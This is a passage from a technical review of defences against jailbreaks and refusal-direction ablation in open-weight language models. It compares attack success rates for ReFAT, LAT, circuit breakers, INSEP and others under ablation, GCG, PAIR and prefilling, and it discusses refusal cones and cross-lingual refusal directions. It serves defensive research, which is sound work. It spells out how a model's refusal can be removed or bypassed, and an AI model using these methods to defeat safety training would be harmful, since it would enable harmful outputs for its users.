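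They attribute the improvement to the diversity of the interventions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with no intervention, with one direction optimised towards a fixed harmful answer, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, and with all 512. The 64 dissimilar directions protected the model as well as the full set, and both did better than the single direction. This shows that 64 directions are enough, but not that they have to be dissimilar. In a separate test, robustness improved little beyond 64 directions anyway. The comparison didn't include training with 64 similar directions, which would separate the effect of diversity from that of number.

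## Defences built another way: do ablation scores predict input scores?

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train on ablation, which gives them an advantage when a test uses it, so models defended by other methods provide a fairer check. If ablation and hostile prompts exploit the same weakness, a model that resists one should also resist the other. Defended models do tend to resist both better than undefended ones, but for some models the two attacks' success rates differ by as much as 90 percentage points.

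### Four defences that don't use ablation

R2D2 trains a model on GCG suffixes, CAT on small shifts in its token embeddings, and LAT on harmful changes that an adversary makes to its residual stream. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) let the adversary change the residual stream at four layers of Llama-3-8B to make a specific harmful answer more likely. They limited the length of the change at each layer and applied it only to the prompt tokens.

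The LAT model's training also included refusal training and embedding attacks like those in CAT, so its scores don't isolate the effect of LAT. Refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the full combination cut it to 0.9%.

Circuit breakers target the harmful answer and not the decision to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a model with the loss

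$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert.$$

Here $x_s$ is harmful text, $x_r$ is ordinary text, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations before and after the change. The first term pushes activations on harmful text to a right angle with the original ones, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. During training, $c_s$ falls by half while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same value. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues found it practical to train on harmful answers with the user's request removed. After training, a model that begins a harmful answer should lose the activations it needs to continue.

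### Where the rankings agree

Yu and colleagues tested six versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with each version's rank in brackets (1 is the safest).

| Version | Ablation | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 10.4 (1) | 11.5 (1) | 13.3 (3) |
| CAT | 36.5 (2) | 16.1 (2) | 11.8 (2) |
| R2D2 | 43.9 (3) | 19.4 (3) | 22.5 (4) |
| LAT | 45.0 (4) | 20.7 (4) | 9.1 (1) |
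| Refusal training | 50.8 (5) | 29.1 (5) | 28.3 (6) |
| Untrained | 53.3 (6) | 29.9 (6) | 27.1 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of version $i$, and there are $n$ versions, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For PAIR, every $d_i$ is zero, so the correlation with ablation is 1. For GCG, the squared differences add up to 16, which gives $1-96/210$, or 0.54. Only one in 720 random orders would match the ablation order perfectly, but about 15% would match it at least as closely as GCG's does.

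Six models from one study, each trained only once, are weak evidence. With 400 prompts, a success rate near 20% has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.3-point gap between R2D2 and LAT under PAIR. The correlation between ablation and GCG scores also depends on the two versions without adversarial training, which do badly on every test. Among the other four models, the correlation is −0.4, and LAT has the lowest GCG score but the highest ablation score.

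The same study reports correlations of 0.9 for both attacks across five versions of Mistral-7B, and 0.8 for both across four versions of Gemma-7B. Zou and colleagues provide a partly independent check, using an internal attack that adds or subtracts a direction linked to refusal. Across their six models, this attack's scores have a correlation of 0.77 with GCG's and 0.54 with PAIR's. The six include both Mistral and Llama-3 models, so some of the agreement and disagreement reflects the base model.

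In that study, circuit breakers cut the success rate of the internal attack on Llama-3-8B from 91.2% to 8.7%, and no text attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. Against Mistral-7B trained with R2D2, the internal attack succeeded 30.7% of the time. GCG, which the model had been trained against, succeeded 7.8% of the time and PAIR 59.9%, so no single score could have predicted both text-attack results.

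A more recent defence also does well on both kinds of test. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models using probes (classifiers that read the activations) and keeps updating the probes during training. Removing refusal directions changed these models' harmfulness scores by −0.03 to +0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the standard Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The probe-trained models also stayed fairly safe under prefilling and one other attack, though neither attack was adapted to the defence.

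*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlates with the success of held-out text attacks. This supports using internal attacks to look for weaknesses that text tests might miss, but it doesn't show that ablation in particular is a good predictor.

### LAT: safe under text attacks, open to ablation

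Xie and colleagues compared DeepRefusal with LAT, CAT and circuit breakers. They ablated each model along its own refusal direction and along the direction from the original chat model. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash where no score was reported.

| Model | Code-formatted | GCG | Prefilling | Ablation, own direction | Ablation, original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 87.1 | 24.0 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
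| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 49.0 | 34.0 | 30.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 4.4 | 14.0 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, circuit breakers | 42.1 | 24.0 | 5.4 | 66.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7B, untrained | 89.6 | 46.0 | 17.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.5 | 27.8 |

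LAT nearly eliminated the success of GCG and prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B but left ablation almost as effective as before. Mishra and colleagues also found that LAT lowered the success rate of a simple prefilling attack from 0.928 to 0.000, but that of steering only from 0.990 to 0.910.

The 45.0% that Yu and colleagues report for LAT under ablation looks much better than these figures, but the three studies used different tests.

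| | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Reset to the harmless mean, with a direction for each layer | Project to zero along one selected direction | Subtract one selected vector at one layer |
| Harmful prompts | 400 | 500 | 572 |
| What counts as success | Average verdict of three judge models | Judge not named | No stock refusal phrase |
| Untrained Llama-3-8B under the edit | 53.3% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
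| LAT version under the edit | 45.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Most of the gap existed before any defence. LAT prevented 16% of the successes in the first study, 2% in the second and 8% in the third, so it gave little protection against ablation in all three. The third study's figure may overstate the harm because of its loose measure of success.

Scores for text attacks also vary between studies. PAIR succeeded 20.7% of the time when Yu and colleagues tested it against the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 3.3%, using different prompts and a different judge.

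LAT's weakness may come partly from its training, in which the adversary changes only the prompt's activations. Projection and steering also edit activations at every token of the answer, so they keep suppressing refusal as the model writes. LAT's limit on the size of the adversary's changes may also have kept them smaller than an ablation's. Mishra and colleagues steered at only one layer, so the failure doesn't require editing many.

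### Circuit breakers: the score depends on the direction

In Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers seem to show the opposite mismatch. Ablating the model's own refusal direction succeeded 1.2% of the time, while code-formatted requests succeeded 45.7%.

The low ablation score may come from a poor choice of direction. Ablation with the original model's direction succeeded 48.0% of the time, close to the rate for code-formatted requests. Circuit breakers change the model's activations on harmful text, so the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless text may mostly reflect that change. Ablating this difference would then leave the model's remaining refusal mechanism intact, while ablating the original direction would still disrupt it.

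Using the original direction would fail in Llama-2-7B, where it gave only 7.9%, compared with 66.0% for the model's own direction. An evaluator therefore has to try both and keep the higher score. CAT's 0.6% in Llama-2-7B is also hard to interpret, because it comes only from the original direction. In the study by Yu and colleagues, ablation along each model's own directions succeeded against CAT 36.5% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 64–67% in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

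A low ablation score can also result from broken output. Xie and colleagues say that circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish, and they cite a fall in Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.4% to 42.8%. The 42.8% figure may be a copying error, since their table gives exactly the same GSM8K and MMLU scores for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues found that general ability hardly changed in either model. Gibberish in reply to a harmful request is harmless, but because it also scores low, a low score doesn't show that the model can still refuse after ablation.

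The reason code-formatted requests get past circuit breakers is less clear. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm and found that protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training data. Harmful material written as code may be too different from the ordinary answers used in training. That difference wouldn't explain why the same defence worked much better in Gemma-7B, where code-formatted requests succeeded only 9.8% of the time.

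### A stronger attack or a different weakness

Ablation may be stronger than any available prompt, which would explain the LAT results and still let ablation stand in for the worst case. A model could then fail under ablation yet be safe from anyone who can only send text, but a model that withstood ablation would also withstand prompts. Mishra and colleagues' proof that prompts almost surely can't reproduce a steered state makes this difference in strength possible but doesn't establish it.

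But the two tests seem to differ in more than strength, because they can rank the same defences in opposite orders. In Gemma-7B, Yu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often against CAT than against plain refusal training (14.9% vs 54.7%), while ablation succeeded more often (64.4% vs 44.2%). Both gaps are far larger than the sampling error. Xie and colleagues found another reversal in Llama-3-8B, where LAT was much safer under GCG than refusal training with prefilled answers (2% vs 50%) but less safe under ablation (91.0% vs 77.7%).

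A toy example shows how such reversals can arise. Suppose a language model refuses when $r+s$ exceeds 4, where $r$ is the refusal coordinate and $s$ is a backup signal in another direction. A text attack lowers $r$ by 5, while ablation resets $r$ to its average on harmless prompts, which is 2.

| Model | $r$ | $s$ | Sum under the text attack | Sum under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 1 (answers) | 2 (answers) |
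| Trained to a stronger refusal signal | 10 | 0 | 5 (refuses) | 2 (answers) |
| Trained to use a backup signal | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 (answers) | 4.5 (refuses) |

Strengthening the main refusal signal helps against a text attack that can lower it only so far, but not against ablation, which erases it. The backup signal helps against ablation but is too weak to make up for what the text attack removes. So ablation tests whether the model can refuse without its main signal, while many adversarial prompts may test how hard that signal is to suppress.

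CAT and LAT may strengthen the usual signal, and LAT also changes the geometry of refusal, but none of these scores measures the mechanism directly. A stronger signal could also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), which develops another defence, reports that LAT and circuit breakers sharply increased refusals of borderline harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues' results fit this idea less well, because Llama-3-8B refused 28.5% of risky-sounding harmless prompts with LAT and 16.5% with circuit breakers, compared with 39.5% with plain refusal training.

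Ablation also doesn't always set an upper limit on what prompts can do. For Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the limit holds only if the tester finds the more damaging direction. For Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, code-formatted requests succeeded 15.4% of the time and ablation 0.2%, though the ablation test used only a direction from a refusal-trained version. The same kind of gap was much wider for Mistral-7B with DeepRefusal. A weak internal attack could partly explain each of these low ablation scores. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that a few simple changes raised the success of embedding attacks on circuit-breaker models to 100%, from the 10–16% reported by the defence's developers.

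Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report vulnerability to prompts separately from vulnerability to internal edits. The reversals support this even for a developer who cares only about prompts. If such a developer had used ablation scores to choose between CAT and refusal training for Gemma-7B, they would have picked the model that GCG defeats more than three times as often.

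## Studies of refusal that is spread over several directions

Removing one direction can imitate an attack only if that direction carries most of the refusal signal. In the last toy example, a backup signal in another direction let a model withstand ablation. Researchers have found several directions that affect refusal even in undefended models, and training can change how much of the signal each carries.

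### Refusal cones

In a refusal cone, as Wollschläger and colleagues define it, adding any direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out defeats refusal without changing answers to harmless prompts. With perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ as its edges, the cone is

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

A one-dimensional cone is a single direction, and a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The coefficients can't be negative, because adding one edge and subtracting another could strengthen and weaken refusal at once.

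Wollschläger and colleagues found the cone's edges by gradient search, using the same losses as for a single optimised direction. They applied these losses both to random directions inside the cone and to its edges, which tend to fail first. They then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and projected them out one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone performed worse as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in small models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate refusal directions, since an activation has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. In Gemma-2-2B, attack success did not improve beyond four dimensions.

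A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several ways of refusing. Suppose a model refuses when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 5, and a harmful prompt has the activation $(4,4)$. Projecting out either axis lowers the sum from 8 to 4, and projecting out the direction halfway between them lowers it to 0. Removing any direction from one positive axis to the other stops the refusal, and adding it strengthens the refusal, so the model has a two-dimensional cone. But refusal still depends on a single linear score, and removing the halfway direction lowers that score the most. If harmless prompts average $(0,0)$, that direction is also the mean difference. Refusal cones are therefore compatible with the worst-case reading of Yu and colleagues' claim.

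### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Finding separate mechanisms requires directions that can change without affecting each other. Orthogonal directions can still affect each other, because a later layer can read the coordinate along one and write to the other. Suppose an activation has coordinates of 4 and 2 along two orthogonal directions, and the next layer adds half of each coordinate to the other. The table shows the result when an edit removes one direction both before and after that layer.

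| Edit | Coordinates before the layer | Coordinates after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (5, 4) |
| Remove the first direction | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Remove the second direction | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

Removing the first direction lowers the final coordinate along the second from 4 to 2, and removing the second lowers the final coordinate along the first from 5 to 4.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in Gemma-2-2B when they searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean difference. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The directions in the table fail this test. If the rest of the activation has length 20, removing the first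 direction lowers the activation's cosine similarity with the second from 0.19 to 0.10.

Once their search penalized such changes, they found a direction independent of the mean difference, and then others independent of all the earlier ones. Removing a direction found later in the search worked less well, but still clearly better than removing a random vector. In Gemma-2-2B, attack success rose with each further direction removed, and removing four or more independent directions raised it more than removing the mean difference alone. Removing several mean differences from different layers brought no such increase. ReFAT's edit may therefore miss part of what this model uses to refuse, although removing four directions is also a larger change than removing one.

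Prompts can suppress at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues ran GCG with an extra term that rewarded suffixes for suppressing the first independent direction. The suffixes significantly weakened the signal along that direction and succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction did. The search also rewarded an affirmative answer, so the suffixes may have weakened the signal along the mean difference too. But they did weaken the first independent direction's signal, which ablating the mean difference leaves nearly unchanged.

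Some evidence suggests that these directions are not distinct mechanisms. Brugere and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joad and colleagues, which found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. But steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the choice of direction may mostly affect how a model words its refusal.

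### Latent adversarial training and the share of one direction

Adversarial training can change how much of the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts lies in a few directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compares the original Llama-2-7B chat model with two further-trained versions, one trained against perturbed text embeddings and the other against perturbations to the residual stream at the fourth layer (LAT). The study takes 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracts the activations within each pair, and splits the differences into perpendicular components. It also ablates each model's own refusal direction and counts refusals on 520 harmful requests.

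| Model | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT put about 74% of the variance into two components, although the researchers had expected it to disperse the refusal signal. The 95% confidence intervals for LAT (13.7–20.1%) and the original model (16.9–23.9%) overlap, so the results don't establish that LAT made ablation more effective. They do show that embedding-space training gave more protection. Removing the direction from the LAT model did the most damage in all three models, which suggests that LAT made the direction easier to estimate.

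The share of variance is only a rough guide to the share of the refusal signal, because the instructions in a pair also differ in topic. The study also didn't include text attacks. LAT protected Llama-3-8B well against text attacks but left it vulnerable to ablation, so a concentrated refusal signal isn't necessarily easy for a prompt to suppress.

### Varied refusals and stable rank

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of OLMo-2-1B, traces the concentration of refusal in one direction to the wording of safety data, in which many refusals begin with the same word. When a model trains on the first token of a refusal, the gradient pushes its final activation towards the vector that the model uses to score that token. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same direction.

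Labunets measures concentration by stable rank. Let each row of a matrix $M$ be one harmful prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation, so that the rows average to the refusal feature. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $M$, then

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the part of the rows' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all rows are parallel and $k$ if they spread equally over $k$ directions. For example, squared singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.25, while 4, 3 and 3 give 2.5. If the variance shares for Llama-2-7B are shares of squared singular values, the stable ranks are about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the original model and 2.3 for embedding-space training.

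In OLMo-2-1B, the activations for sets of 60 harmful prompts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. The stable rank of the refusals' openings is one divided by the frequency of the most common first token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if they are split evenly among four first tokens. Labunets predicted that raising this number would also raise the stable rank of the activations and so weaken ablation.

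To test this, Labunets taught the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Separate training runs used refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, in balanced numbers. Labunets compared the models at the earliest checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions, so that their refusal rates were similar before ablation. With more first tokens, the stable rank rose in the middle and later layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 points with 16. In both runs, the effect peaked early and then declined, so the length of training also mattered.

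In a second experiment, which did not change the model's weights, Labunets chose subsets of 80 harmful prompts whose reference refusals had between 1 and 16 different openings. Ablation removed slightly fewer refusals in subsets with a higher stable rank. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, since the subsets also contained different prompts.

Labunets tested only single-direction ablation, with the direction estimated from the same prompts it was then used on. The tests included no suffixes, rewritten requests or other input attacks, so it is unknown whether varied openings protect a model against them. Varied openings could even make ReFAT less effective. If the mean difference carries less of the refusal signal, subtracting it during training imitates an attack less well, and the model has less to learn from it.

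### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to stop attackers from estimating a new refusal direction after training. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along the refusal direction and trains the model to reduce that separation. If $p$ is a prompt's coordinate along $\hat r$ in one layer, the separation is

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p]+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}.$$

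If the two groups have averages of 6 and 2 and each has a variance of 1, $d$ is 8. The model can lower $d$ by bringing the averages closer together or by increasing the spread within the groups, but not by shrinking all its activations, which would reduce the numerator and denominator by the same factor. At each step, the trainer selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate and recomputes the direction from them.

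Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP and six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each defence against four attacks that remove refusal by editing weights, and against prefilling. They scored harm from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. The overall score multiplies safety by retained MMLU accuracy and by the worst of three measures of usefulness: coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless prompts. The table gives averages over the eight models for the defences discussed earlier.

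| Defence | Harm, all five attacks | Harm, prefilling only | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.799 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.003 | 0.517 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.161 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.286 | 0.556 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.339 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.503 | 0.391 |

ReFAT left the models more vulnerable on average than no defence, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvements Yu and colleagues reported. Brugere and colleagues used ReFAT's published default settings, mostly on models that Yu and colleagues had not tried, and their attackers could choose the most damaging layer. Tuning matters in this comparison. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, the overall score for circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76, though INSEP still did better.

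Harmful and harmless prompts remain separable after INSEP training. In Llama-3.2-1B, a random harmful prompt had a higher coordinate along the estimated refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, about the rate expected by chance. But a linear classifier using another direction still ranked the pair correctly 99.9% of the time. Some difference has to remain, or the model couldn't refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. When Brugere and colleagues also removed the classifier's direction, the harm score stayed at 0.04. They didn't test an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended models.

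Prefilling is the only attack in the comparison that doesn't change the model's weights, and INSEP trains on prefilled answers. The separability term doesn't visibly add to the protection against prefilling. When Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without the term, harm under mean-difference ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while harm under prefilling went from 0.02 to 0.01. As with DeepRefusal, one part of the training protects against ablation and another against prefilled answers. INSEP's results therefore don't show whether reducing separability helps against suffixes or rewritten requests.

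### Which prompts define the direction

Researchers usually estimate the refusal feature from English prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether its direction depends on the language by translating the prompts into 13 other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing a direction estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in every language that the models normally handle safely. The directions for different languages were approximately parallel.

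The exception was Yoruba, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9% of harmful requests without any edit. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) followed this up with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model answers harmful requests in each language before any edit, and how often it answers harmful requests in English after the refusal direction estimated from that language is removed.

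| Language | Harmful requests answered, no edit | English requests answered, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | near 100% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 33% |

The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests, and removing it didn't raise compliance in Bashkir either. This is probably because the model seldom refuses in Bashkir, so its average activation on harmful Bashkir prompts contains little refusal signal to extract by subtraction. Adding the English direction still lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The harmful prompts used to compute a refusal direction therefore have to be ones the model would refuse.

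Yu and colleagues attributed one of ReFAT's failures in other languages, an answer in Italian, to the narrow range of text used to compute the refusal feature. But Wang and colleagues found that the English refusal direction also controls refusal in Italian. Refusal is not generally weak in Italian either, since the unedited Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2.6% of harmful Italian requests, compared with 1.9% of English ones. The failure may therefore have more to do with the suffix than with the text used to compute the feature.

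Even when languages share a refusal direction, ablating it may not stand in for worst-case prompts in all of them. Wang and colleagues report that models often separate harmful and harmless prompts poorly outside English. Suppose a model refuses when the refusal coordinate exceeds 4, and harmful prompts average 6 in English and 4.5 in Korean. Resetting the coordinate to 2 stops refusal in both languages, but an attack on an average harmful prompt has to lower it by 2 in English and only 0.5 in Korean. Training under ablation in English might teach the model to refuse without the feature, yet leave it poor at recognising harm in Korean. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.2% of harmful Korean requests without any attack.

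### When the direction changes during training

Once a refusal direction exists, ordinary post-training seems to change it little. Labunets compared released versions of OLMo-2-1B from successive training stages. The base model had no direction whose removal noticeably affected refusals. One appeared after supervised fine-tuning and stayed closely aligned with the final direction through the later stages. Removing it was much more effective in those later versions, even though the stable rank had hardly changed, so neither the direction nor the stable rank fully determines how well ablation works.

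Training aimed at the refusal mechanism can change the direction much more. Llama-3-8B trained with circuit breakers withstood ablation along its own refusal direction but not along the original model's. ReFAT recomputes the feature every four steps to track such changes, but this works only while the feature is large enough to estimate. Let $s$ be the squared error of an estimate divided by the squared length of the true feature. If errors are independent, the cosine between two estimates is about $1/(1+s)$, and the cosine between each estimate and the true direction is about $1/\sqrt{1+s}$.

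Brugere and colleagues report that, in Llama-3.2-1B, estimates of the refusal direction from separate sets of 300 prompts per class had a cosine of 0.99 with each other in the undefended model and about 0.8 after INSEP. ReFAT uses 32 prompts per class, which makes $s$ about nine times as large. By this rough calculation, a ReFAT estimate would have a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction in the undefended model and about 0.55 after training like INSEP's.

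The feature also shrank to about a tenth of its original length in that model. Subtracting it would barely change the activations, even though the model still refuses harmful requests and represents harmful and harmless prompts differently. Ablation can therefore stop being a good surrogate for worst-case inputs during training. The model would pass an ablation test because the edit no longer removes much of its refusal signal, but a prompt might still suppress that signal in another way.
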